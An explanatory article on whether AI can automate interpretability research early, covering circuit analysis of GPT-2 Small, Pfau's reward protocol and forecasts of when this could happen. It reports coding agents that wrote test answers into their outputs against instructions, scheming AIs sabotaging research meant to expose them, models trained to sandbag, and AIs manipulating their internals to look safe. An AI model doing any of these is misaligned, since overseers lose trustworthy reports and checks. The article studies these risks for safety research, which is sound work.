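# Arguments that interpretability is among the first research fields AI can automate

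## Interpretability research and what it means to automate it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Networks such as large language models acquire their abilities in training. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and almost never do. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the trained network produces its outputs, so that people can predict those outputs, correct them, or spot dangerous tendencies early. Some researchers now expect AI systems to take over much of this work sooner than the work of other fields. This expectation can mean different things, depending on what interpretability researchers do and which other fields are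 being compared.

### Inside GPT-2 Small

One example can introduce most of the vocabulary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model continues with "Mary", as an English speaker would. The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI). The sentence names two people and repeats the subject, John, and the right continuation is the indirect object, Mary.

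GPT-2 Small consists of about 124 million numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Given a sentence, the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes many more numbers, called activations, which differ from sentence to sentence. For each token, the model keeps a list of 768 activations, the residual stream, and passes it through twelve layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it. Each layer also contains twelve attention heads, for a total of 144, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Across 100,000 IOI sentences, the indirect object had a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56. Wang and colleagues used this gap, the logit difference, to measure how well the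 model or any part of it does the task.

Anyone who has downloaded the model can read and overwrite any of these numbers. Researchers call this white-box access. An ordinary user sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

Knowing what the numbers represent is harder. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected all 144 heads and estimated that about 90% have at least two unrelated roles. One head both repeats digits from earlier in a text and helps to complete web addresses. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations (in effect, weighted combinations of the 768 numbers) that each seem to represent one property of the input or the computation.

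The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. In the version that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) use in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, a list of activations **a** goes through two steps:

**f** = ReLU(W_enc(**a** − b_dec) + b_enc)

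**â** = W_dec **f** + b_dec

The autoencoder learns the W and b terms. The first line turns **a** into a longer list **f** of feature strengths, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second line multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to give **â**, a reconstruction of **a**. Training minimises the squared error between **a** and **â** plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero on any given input.

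Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran 300 IOI sentences through a published autoencoder that has 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small's 768 activations. One feature, which a language model had labeled "cryptographic keys", was almost inactive except on the 45 sentences in which the gift was "the keys". GPT-2 Small failed to produce the right name on 42 of those 45 when generating freely. If a stray association with encryption were disrupting the task, removing the feature from the activations should have raised accuracy on those sentences, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature did not explain the failures, even though its label was sensible and it correlated very strongly with them.

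Researchers test what causes a model's behaviour by intervening on the model. In activation patching, they run it on one input, replace a chosen activation with its value from another input, and measure the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. For example, the clean input could be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted input a version with three unrelated names. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Wang and colleagues were looking for a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out a behaviour.

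### From question to published claim

Wang and colleagues began by choosing a behaviour to study. They picked IOI because it occurs in real language and yet has a simple solution: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They also prepared matching sentences with three unrelated names, where no single answer is right. Sharkey and colleagues argue that researchers in the field have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to study an arbitrary behaviour.

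The team then searched for the components involved, working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head passes to selected later components without changing what it passes to the others. One head at a time, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its value from the three-name sentence. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching three of them sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching two others increased it. The team then found four earlier heads that influence those three, and repeated the procedure to find what influences the four.

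To turn the list of heads into an explanation, the team had to propose what each one does. The three heads that raised the logit difference attended mostly to the indirect object, which suggested that they find the right name and copy it. If so, they should copy names in general. To test this, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team named these three the Name Mover Heads. The four heads that influence them, the S-Inhibition Heads, reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name, using information from earlier heads that detect the repetition.

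The most instructive check was probably the one that went badly wrong. The team knocked out all the Name Movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. The team then identified eight of these backup heads and added them to the circuit. Sharkey and colleagues describe this loop of guessing and testing as the least formulaic part of a circuit project. Researchers rely on intuition, design custom experiments, and stop when the explanation satisfies them. Papers usually report only the final description.

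The final circuit had 26 heads in seven groups. With every other head knocked out, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is a measure of faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit reproduces what the model does when the rest is removed or replaced. The team also tested whether the circuit was complete. Random checks suggested that it was, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. They then predicted from their explanation that if the model relies on spotting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. An extra sentence that mentioned the indirect object again raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the share was 0.4%.

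Wang and colleagues reported gaps in their result. They did not know what determines where the S-Inhibition Heads attend, what the model's non-attention layers contribute, or what signal marks the position of the repeated name. Two years later Kissane and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to identify that signal, which records whether the repeated name came after the word "and". They confirmed this by patching. Activations from sentences with different names and extra filler, but the same order around "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference, compared with 43% for activations from sentences that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and".

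In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked at the sentences GPT-2 Small gets wrong. With the other heads averaged out, the published circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The circuit therefore explains the model's correct answers well but its errors poorly, which the original faithfulness figure could not have revealed.

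### Two kinds of automation

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguishes two meanings of "automating research". In pipeline automation, AI carries out a research procedure that humans designed. In research automation, AI chooses the questions, designs the experiments and draws the conclusions itself.

The IOI project involved both kinds of work. Wang and colleagues showed how to trace a circuit by patching, which turned tracing into a procedure. A team led by Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the IOI paper, then wrote a program called ACDC that finds the relevant components for a given task but does not describe what they do. Pipelines also label features, and one produced the label "cryptographic keys". Choosing to study IOI was the other kind of work, as was deciding what to do when the knockout failed. Sharkey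 and colleagues warn that automating the current pipelines from end to end would still not yield satisfactory explanations, because the methods themselves need to improve.

Many systems fall in between. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent, a language model that plans and runs experiments through software tools over many steps. Humans gave it a task, 20 example sentences and a list of the heads in a known circuit. For each head, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to tell them apart, read the results and repeated the process, making about 14 tool calls per head. On the IOI task, it replaced giving with talking to test whether a head responds only to giving. The agent was designing experiments, though humans had already chosen the question and found the heads. *Understanding AI from the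 Inside*, a 2026 review of the field, describes a growing group of agents that select and apply interpretability tools themselves. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on discovery with sparse autoencoders, and reports that they can design contrasts to rule out false leads but often misinterpret their measurements.

Research automation also comes in degrees. Hobbhahn expects AI to manage well-defined projects of 30 minutes, then of four hours, then less defined ones of a day or more, and eventually months-long projects with ideas as good as a leading researcher's. Within interpretability, he ranks small variations on existing methods as the easiest work to automate and new paradigms as the hardest.

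### Full automation and speed-up

A field is fully automated when it no longer needs human researchers. A speed-up is a weaker condition, in which people stay involved but the field advances faster than it would have without AI. A tenfold speed-up means the field makes ten years of progress in one year.

The share of tasks that AI performs is a poor guide to the speed-up. Suppose that coding and running experiments takes 80 hours of a hypothetical 100-hour project, and that choosing questions and judging results takes the other 20. If AI does the first part twenty times faster, the project takes 4 + 20 = 24 hours, a speed-up of about four. Even if AI does that part instantly, the speed-up is only five. When AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole project goes faster by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*), assuming that the steps happen one after another. This shows why automating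 coding and experiments very well can still leave a field well short of a tenfold speed-up, and why a tenfold speed-up does not require full automation. Limits other than human thinking time can also hold a field back. Hobbhahn mentions work that depends on scarce computing power and on a company's willingness to allocate it.

### Four meanings of "first"

The statement that interpretability will be among the first fields AI automates can mean any of the following:

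- AI will automate interpretability earlier than most sciences, such as biology or materials research.
- AI will automate it earlier than other alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.
- AI will automate it earlier than capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able or cheaper, for instance through better training methods or agent software.
- AI will automate it before there are AI systems with dangerous open-ended abilities.

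A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone who thinks that all research done entirely on computers will be automated early would expect interpretability to be automated before laboratory biology, but not necessarily before capabilities research, which is also done on computers. Someone else might think interpretability is the easiest part of alignment to automate and still expect all of alignment research to be automated later than capabilities research. A person could also expect capabilities research to be automated first, but interpretability to follow soon enough to be useful before any system becomes dangerous. Interpretability could also be automated before capabilities research but still too late, if systems become dangerous while people are doing most of the research in both fields.

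Unlike the other comparisons, the one with dangerous AI sets a field against a level of ability, so the answer depends on what counts as dangerous. All four comparisons also depend on the kind of automation, because different parts of a field can be automated at different times. Hobbhahn, for example, expects AI to take on much of the technical work of evaluating and monitoring models before it can help much with working out which threats to look for. Two people who agree on every date can still disagree about whether interpretability was automated first, if one dates its automation from the first reliable labelling pipeline and the other from the first tenfold speed-up.

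## The case that interpretability can be automated early

The argument for an early date starts from the nature of the work. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Researchers have full access to what they study. They can read and change every weight and activation in a network.
2. Experiments are cheap and fast, because they run entirely in software.
3. A machine can score an explanation, so nobody has to judge each one by hand.
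4. The work divides into many small tasks that AIs can do side by side.
5. Mature toolkits exist for the standard methods, so an AI can start from procedures that already work.

The conclusion is that AI will take over interpretability, or greatly speed it up, earlier than most other research. This follows only if AI systems become good at short, well-defined tasks with clear feedback before they become good at long, vague ones. Hobbhahn makes a similar assumption in a forecast that begins with well-defined 30-minute projects. The five premises come from different people, and nobody quoted below states all of them.

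### Many small tasks

Holden Karnofsky made an early version of the argument in *Success without dignity* (2023), which sketches how humanity could avoid an AI takeover with some luck and without many good decisions. He writes that once developers have safe AI of roughly human level, AIs can do much of the safety research. He thinks interpretability is particularly promising for this, because AIs "might grind through large numbers of analyses relatively quickly" to work out how a bigger and more advanced system thinks. He adds in a footnote that large numbers of relatively narrow automated researchers could do the work. He says the post as a whole draws heavily on conversations with others, especially Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman.

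The footnote matters for the timing because, if narrow AIs are enough, automation can begin before any one system can do everything a human researcher does. Developers can make up for the limits of each AI by running more of them.

Interpretability has plenty of work for AI to do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei reports that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic used another AI system to list the features and identify what they mean. If a person needed five minutes per feature, labelling 30 million would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 working years. Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would take more than 40,000 working years to label at the same rate.

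Labelling features is easy to split among many workers because nobody needs one feature's label to label the next. The search for circuits is harder to split. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and was still working on automating the search for the millions it expected to exist. In the IOI project, each round of the search started from the heads found in the previous round, so extra workers could not have run the rounds in parallel.

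### Access, cost and tools

Amodei encourages neuroscientists to consider interpretability, partly because collecting data from an artificial network is much easier than collecting it from a brain. A researcher can run a sentence through a network twice, change one attention head the second time, and know that nothing else differed. An AI agent can run this experiment as well as a person can, because the experiment requires no laboratory or manual work.

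In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many of their claims causally, for example by removing a component and seeing what changes. Toolkits for such tests already exist. Tan says that general-purpose agents such as Claude Code will already search for a circuit in a given model when asked.

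These advantages favour interpretability over laboratory biology, but capabilities researchers share most of them, including full access to their models. Any advantage over capabilities research would have to come from needing less compute. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the guide to activation patching, expects interpretability to be about as automatable as other AI research, and maybe more so because it is less limited by hardware. A capabilities researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, while an interpretability researcher can usually experiment on a model someone else has already trained. Amodei also says that many parts of the field do not need huge computing resources.

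This could matter a great deal if hardware is the main limit on automated research. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* lists the computing needs of agents, particularly agents that run their own machine-learning experiments, among the factors that might prevent automation in practice. Interpretability agents run such experiments too. Tan warns that interpretability "is not free" and that agents will need to allocate their resources well.

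The toolkits are probably the least important part of the argument. David Demitri Africa lists training a sparse autoencoder on a chosen layer, with the settings already specified, among the tasks that AI is already substantially automating. His other examples are running benchmarks on a new model and building a debate or control protocol from a specification, so good tools do not obviously favour interpretability over the rest of alignment research. It is also unclear how mature the tools are. In MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, the researcher Sarah Schwettmann says that interpretability has no "one-size-fits-all approach" and that most procedures are specific to one question or one type of model. But AI can write software, so missing tools would probably delay automation rather than prevent it.

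### Why the argument needs machine scoring

If a program can score explanations, an agent can try a hundred of them overnight and keep the best. A program can compute faithfulness for any proposed circuit, as in the 87% figure Wang and colleagues reported for theirs. OpenAI's 2023 method scores a written explanation of a neuron by how well a language model can use it to predict the neuron's activations.

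Without machine scoring, most of the speed-up disappears. Suppose AI labels all 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet instantly, but a person needs one minute to check each label. The checking would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. People could check a sample instead, but they would then have to trust the rest. Tan thinks that by 2025 the field's bottleneck had already shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce. His group is building a second agent to review the output, because he believes automation will not advance interpretability unless evaluation is also automated to some extent.

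*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a forum post, argues for automating interpretability, and its argument "relies crucially" on verifying progress automatically. The post contrasts interpretability with work on corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) and on power-seeking, where progress cannot be verified this way. It concludes that nobody should assume these areas will be automated equally soon without a separate argument that AI can handle them. Automatic verification is therefore the main reason to expect interpretability to be automated before other alignment research.

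The argument also requires full access to the model, because the causal tests that Tan describes involve changing its internals. If the work did not divide into small tasks, AI could automate it only once AI could carry out long projects, which would undermine the claim that automation comes early. If experiments were expensive, that would mostly weaken the comparison with capabilities research.

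The score also has to reward true explanations. The "cryptographic keys" feature correlated very closely with GPT-2 Small's failures but did not explain them, so an agent searching for the strongest correlation would have stopped at the wrong answer. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* similarly acknowledges that naive automation of interpretability may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives.

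### Who gets the extra research time

Heimersheim made his remark about hardware in a mid-2025 forum note. He was answering people who thought researchers should give up on fundamental interpretability if powerful AI is only a few years away, because the work needs many years or decades. Heimersheim replied that people usually expect powerful AI so soon because they expect AI to automate AI research, and that the same automation would give interpretability decades' worth of research in months or years. If interpretability and AI research speed up by a similar factor, he argued, short timelines alone do not make interpretability less useful.

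The arithmetic supports this, but it also shows how limited the conclusion is. Suppose interpretability needs *I* more years of work at today's pace before it can reliably find dangerous tendencies, and capabilities research needs *C* more years to produce dangerous systems. If AI speeds up the two fields by factors *a* and *b*, starting at the same moment, interpretability gets there first only if

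*I*/*a* < *C*/*b*.

When *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel, and the field that started with less work left finishes first. If interpretability needs 20 years and capabilities research needs 10, a tenfold speed-up in both reduces these to two years and one year, so interpretability still finishes later. To finish first, it would need more than twice the speed-up of capabilities research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, however, forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will reach a tenfold speed-up before most areas of safety research.

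Heimersheim was talking about new fundamental approaches, such as theories of how a network performs more computations than it has neurons. He explicitly excluded scaling up existing methods like sparse autoencoders. Hobbhahn ranks new paradigms as the hardest part of interpretability to automate. Machine scoring and small tasks also help least with this kind of work, because a new theory may change what counts as a good explanation. The main remaining reason to expect it to go faster than other AI research is its low hardware needs, and Heimersheim offered that reason only as a "maybe".

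One reply to the note pointed out that only the AIs would straightforwardly get the decades of research time. People would still have only months or years to understand what the AIs were developing, and might have to rely on the AIs' own advice on how to think about it. This is a serious problem for interpretability, which is meant to let people understand a system they do not yet trust. If people cannot follow the explanations, they have to trust the AI that produced them.

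Another commenter doubted that the help would come in time, because AI might start to speed up research greatly only once it had also become dangerous. Some systems might by then be scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims, and might deliberately do poor work on the research meant to expose them. The commenter also thought that the AIs might quickly reinvent what humans had already worked out, which would make early human work less valuable. The commenter tentatively suggested giving research that depends entirely on massive acceleration about a third as much priority if powerful AI is less than about three years away as it would get if powerful AI were more than ten years away.

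Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, gives a reason to do the early work anyway. People can direct AI researchers well only towards questions they already partly understand, so even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could help them choose what to hand over. Nesov had mainly abstract theory in mind, and thought interpretability of language models was more likely to be useful in the short term. Nikola Jurkovic objected in a comment that the AIs will work on an agenda only if they or the people in charge of them decide to pursue it. Another commenter expected AI companies to spend most of their computing power on their own research, leaving outsiders unable to compete. Experiments that need little computing power would make this less of a problem for interpretability, though outsiders would still need access to the models.

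### Why the order matters

In 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, such AI could arrive years before interpretability is reliable, unless the pace of one or the other changes. Amodei's proposals included more interpretability research and limits on chip exports to China. He hoped the limits would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. Automating interpretability research early would be another way to close the gap.

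Early explanations of how models work could help people check later systems. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would be likely to reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and that developers could repeat during training. Anthropic has tried a small version of this, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system for people who know nothing about a model's internals. An expert in another field would ask about the model's behaviour, and the system would turn the question into testable hypotheses about those internals. The expert would receive an explanation in familiar terms and could then request a correction.

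Karnofsky gives a further reason to start with weaker systems. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, he suggests that even a basic ability to read a model's aims would give early warning of trouble and help people use some AIs to supervise others. However, an AI could learn to manipulate its own internals so that it only looks safe. He thinks this is harder than behaving deceptively, but a greater concern with systems far beyond human ability. *Success without dignity* adds that safety research would not have to keep up with capabilities research for long, because one decisive demonstration of danger, or one alignment method that keeps working as systems improve, could be enough.

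All of this depends on early methods still working on later models. Heimersheim thinks methods will still work if they take no human concepts as input and rely on a mathematical regularity in the network, as sparse autoencoders do. If the regularity held from GPT-2 through GPT-5, he sees no reason for it to fail in the next model just because that model uses concepts people don't have. He thinks methods that start from human concepts would probably fail when a model develops concepts of its own. Full circuit analysis, like that of Wang and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, would get gradually worse as models grow more complex, though he thinks researchers would probably notice.

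## The case for training AI directly on a measure of interpretability progress

If a program can score interpretability methods, developers can train an agent on the score so that it gets better at inventing them, rather than only letting it keep its best attempts. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposed this on 21 March 2025 in *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, the forum post that contrasts interpretability with corrigibility and power-seeking.

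Pfau defines interpretability broadly, as any method that uses white-box access to a model and improves on behavioural testing (running the model on inputs and looking at its outputs). A good method lets a second AI answer questions about the model faster or more accurately. A program can measure both improvements without anyone first having to define a feature or a circuit.

Pfau's proposal assumes AI systems that roughly match the research scientists at leading AI companies on well-defined tasks that take a person a month. Pfau wants AI to invent new kinds of analysis, whereas Karnofsky's narrow automated researchers would only have to work through analyses.

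### How the protocol works

The protocol involves a target model and two agents. One agent invents methods for interpreting the target, and the other applies them. Pfau had in mind the way some researchers develop methods and others try them out on new applications. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The inventing agent works on a set of training tasks and writes an interpretability method in the form of code.
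2. A program runs this code once on the target's weights and activations and stores the result, which might be a trained sparse autoencoder or a set of circuits. The code does not know which questions will follow, and the computation used here does not count against it.
3. The applying agent attempts a set of held-out tasks, which the inventing agent has never seen, without the method. The program records its performance and the computation it uses.
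4. The applying agent attempts the same tasks again, this time with the method and the stored result.
5. The program converts the differences into a reward, averages it over the tasks, and uses the average to update the inventing agent. The cycle then starts again.

The agent that applies the method stays the same from one cycle to the next, so any improvement has to come from the method. The held-out tasks test the method as new predictions test a scientific theory, which has to work on a different class of observations from the one it was built on.

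In general form, Pfau's reward is

R = E_{t∼T} [ R_t ( E_{x∼t} [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

Here *I* is the method, *v* is the stored result, *t* is a task and *x* is one input belonging to that task. E stands for an average, so the formula averages the method's results over the inputs in each task, scores each task with its own function R_t, and averages the scores. In the detailed version of the protocol, R_t depends on two quantities: the performance gained, *G*, and the computation saved, *S*. Pfau leaves the exact function open, except that computation counts linearly. The simplest choice is

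R_t = *G* + *w* × *S*

where *w* sets how much a unit of saved computation is worth.

Suppose *w* is 0.1 and there are three held-out tasks. All the numbers below are invented, but the tasks are among Pfau's examples.

| Held-out task | Accuracy without → with the method | Computation without → with the method | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the best score any prompt could get from the model | 70% → 76% | 100 → 40 units | 6 + 6 = 12 |
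| Work out how much each example in a prompt contributes to the answer | 60% → 65% | 50 → 20 units | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Predict which new training sample would improve the model most | 80% → 78% | 30 → 50 units | −2 − 2 = −4 |

The method's reward is the average, about 5.3, even though the method makes the third task slower and less accurate. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, would probably do worse if the inventing agent had built it for a single training task. It would add nothing on the held-out tasks and would use a little compute. Pfau notes that a probe for something useful on every task, such as the model's confidence, could still earn a reward.

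The choice of *w* can decide which method scores higher. A second method that raises accuracy by eight points on every task but saves no computation would earn a reward of 8 and beat the first. If *w* were 0.5, the first method would score about 14.7 and the second would still score 8. Pfau acknowledges that the computation term might work only when developers tune it precisely, and that finding the right setting by experiment could cost too much.

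### Choosing the tasks

Pfau's main practical problem is finding suitable tasks. The answers should be easy to check but take a lot of work to predict from behaviour alone, because otherwise a white-box method has no advantage. Interpretability should also be able, at least in principle, to speed up the work.

The first two conditions are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because developers can find the right answer to a task once, with a brute-force search that uses a lot of compute, and then check every method against it. For the first task in the table, they could try a huge number of prompts and record the best score. Developers also do not need to confirm all three conditions for each task. Tasks that are too easy to predict, or that interpretability cannot help with, only slow the training down, and a program can discard tasks that are hard to check.

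Pfau expects about 25 tasks to be enough for separate training, validation and test sets, which seems few for so much optimisation. The inventing agent never sees the validation tasks, but their rewards shape it in every cycle, so it could gradually adapt to them. Developers would need to keep the test set out of the loop entirely to detect this.

The tasks do not have to concern safety, but a program must be able to verify their answers. Pfau rules out using an AI judge as the training target because, under enough optimisation, the inventing agent would learn what the judge tends to approve of, and its methods would stop explaining the target model. This restriction excludes some of the most useful safety tasks, such as finding the situations in which a model behaves badly, since someone or something usually has to judge what counts as bad behaviour. Developers could still use a judge when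 applying a finished method to such a task, but Pfau is unsure how much optimisation they could apply before the method began to exploit the judge's mistakes.

A more promising option is a game between two teams. A red team modifies a model so that it sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on certain kinds of input. A blue team develops white-box methods to counter the sandbagging, and the organisers test these methods on modifications the blue team has not seen. The correct answers are known because the red team knows what it changed.

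### A working loop with a language model as the reader

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a loop similar to Pfau's, but for much simpler objects. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to invent statistical models that predict a number from a table of data. Each model had to predict accurately and print a description of itself that a language model could use. To score the description, the team fitted the model to synthetic data, gave GPT-4o only the printed text, and asked it questions such as what the model predicts for a certain input. A program then compared the answers with the true values.

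Although the paper calls these tests "LLM-graded", GPT-4o mostly acts as a reader, like Pfau's applying agent, and does not decide which answers are correct. The score still depends on what a language model can easily read, and it does not measure whether reading the description is better than testing the model directly. The agents also designed their models to be readable, whereas Pfau's methods would have to find structure in a large, already trained network.

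The loop produced better models. The agents wrote 467 models across nine runs, and one predicted almost as accurately as TabPFN, the most accurate existing method in the comparison. GPT-4o passed 71% of the held-out tests on that model, compared with 17% on TabPFN.

Some agents also cheated. Singh and colleagues used 43 of their 200 tests for development and held out the other 157. Some models did well on the development tests but much worse on the held-out ones. When the team inspected these models, they often found that the agents had written the answers to the development tests into the descriptions, although they had been instructed not to do this. Among the remaining models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.65, but excluding the suspicious cases raises that figure. The experiment supports Pfau's insistence on held-out tasks.

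It gives less support to his worry about biased judges. When the team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.83 and 0.85, so the agents had probably not relied mainly on quirks of GPT-4o. But the agents only revised their code in response to the scores, typically 50 to 200 times. Pfau's protocol would also train the inventing agent on the reward, giving it much more opportunity to find weaknesses.

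The team also gave ten of the new models to four data-analysis agents and tested them on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets with analyses by human experts. This time GPT-4o was the judge, rating each analysis for correctness, completeness and clarity against the expert version. Average scores rose by 8% to 73%, and the strongest agent gained the least. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their measure captures what people would find readable.

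### Scoring by description length

Pfau also considers a reward based on minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. The description has to include both the explanation and whatever the explanation fails to predict. Suppose that listing a model's behaviour in full takes 5,000 bits. An explanation that takes 1,000 bits to write and leaves 300 bits of behaviour to list separately has a total of 1,300. A longer explanation that takes 2,000 bits and leaves 100 is more accurate but has a worse total, 2,100. (These numbers are also invented.)

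With a score like this, developers might need only one task, because the length penalty would discourage methods that memorise answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research organisation, is looking for a general version, which it calls "surprise accounting". This version would have to compare very different kinds of explanation fairly, such as a circuit and a decomposition of the weights. In 2025, Pfau thought his collection of tasks was more likely to succeed because it requires no theoretical breakthrough and only has to reward useful methods and penalise useless ones in practice. He was optimistic about this, but acknowledged that theoretical progress might be necessary.

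### What the winning methods might look like

Pfau then supposes that the training works and yields methods far better than anything humans have developed. He gives five possible outcomes, with his credence in each:

- **5%:** The method fully translates the network into a form that matches human concepts. Pfau thinks this would come close to solving alignment.
- **35%:** The method finds features, circuits or similar structures that account for much of the network's performance. It might leave unexplained about as much performance as a tenfold increase in computing power provides.
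- **25%:** The result is a collection of separate tools, each good at certain tasks, that gives humans no systematic insight.
- **15%:** Methods that only optimise over inputs and outputs beat interpretability on every reward.
- **20%:** Something else happens.

Each credence is the probability that progress would get stuck at that outcome for a year after the first success. Only the first two outcomes, which together get 40%, clearly provide the kind of understanding that interpretability researchers usually want. Pfau thinks a suitable penalty on description length could prevent the third and fourth.

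Even the second outcome would help with some safety problems more than others. Structures that reveal a model's capabilities would probably also help distinguish deliberate sandbagging from ordinary failure. Pfau sees much less reason to expect them to reveal a long-term scheme. If the scheme extends over ten times as much text as any training input, a method could earn high rewards without representing the model's long-term goals.

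A commenter who works at Timaeus, an organisation that studies how networks learn, found the protocol plausible as automated research "of something", but doubted that it was interpretability. The reward depends on whether an AI can use the stored result, which people might find unreadable. Pfau agreed that the output might not be interpretability in the current sense. He kept the word because the method has to analyse the weights, and because an agent that has not been trained on the result must be able to use it. The second requirement rules out some opaque results, but an AI may be able to use a format that no person can follow, even without being trained on it. Another commenter said that a better score has to go along with better human understanding.

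This objection matters more if people want to check an AI's reasoning for themselves than if developers only want warnings. A method that reliably detects sandbagging is useful as a warning even if nobody understands how it works.

### Reworking the forecast

Pfau expects that inventing new interpretability paradigms will require AI with a time horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. The best-known estimates come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Drawing on METR's early work, Pfau assumed that horizons double every 100 to 250 days, and predicted with 66% confidence that AI would take over the whole process of interpretability research between 2027 and 2030.

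Horizons have since grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released three months before Pfau's post. In spring 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To get from 16 hours to a horizon of *H* hours takes log₂(*H*/16) doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the remaining time is:

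- for 40 hours, log₂(2.5) ≈ 1.3 doublings, or about 5 months;
- for 1,000 hours, log₂(62.5) ≈ 6 doublings, or about 24 months.

Counting from May 2026, this gives a range from autumn 2026 to spring 2028. A doubling time of four months is close to the fastest Pfau assumes. At his slowest rate, 250 days, the same doublings take about 11 and 49 months, so the range becomes spring 2027 to mid-2030. A month of human work, about 160 hours, is 3.3 doublings away, which at four months each means mid-2027.

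The starting point is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee reports that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top is almost four doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months at the faster rate. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so it was hard to put an upper limit on its ability. Even the 40-hour threshold is therefore in a range that METR's tests measured poorly.

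The rate may also change. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It warned that its measure covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

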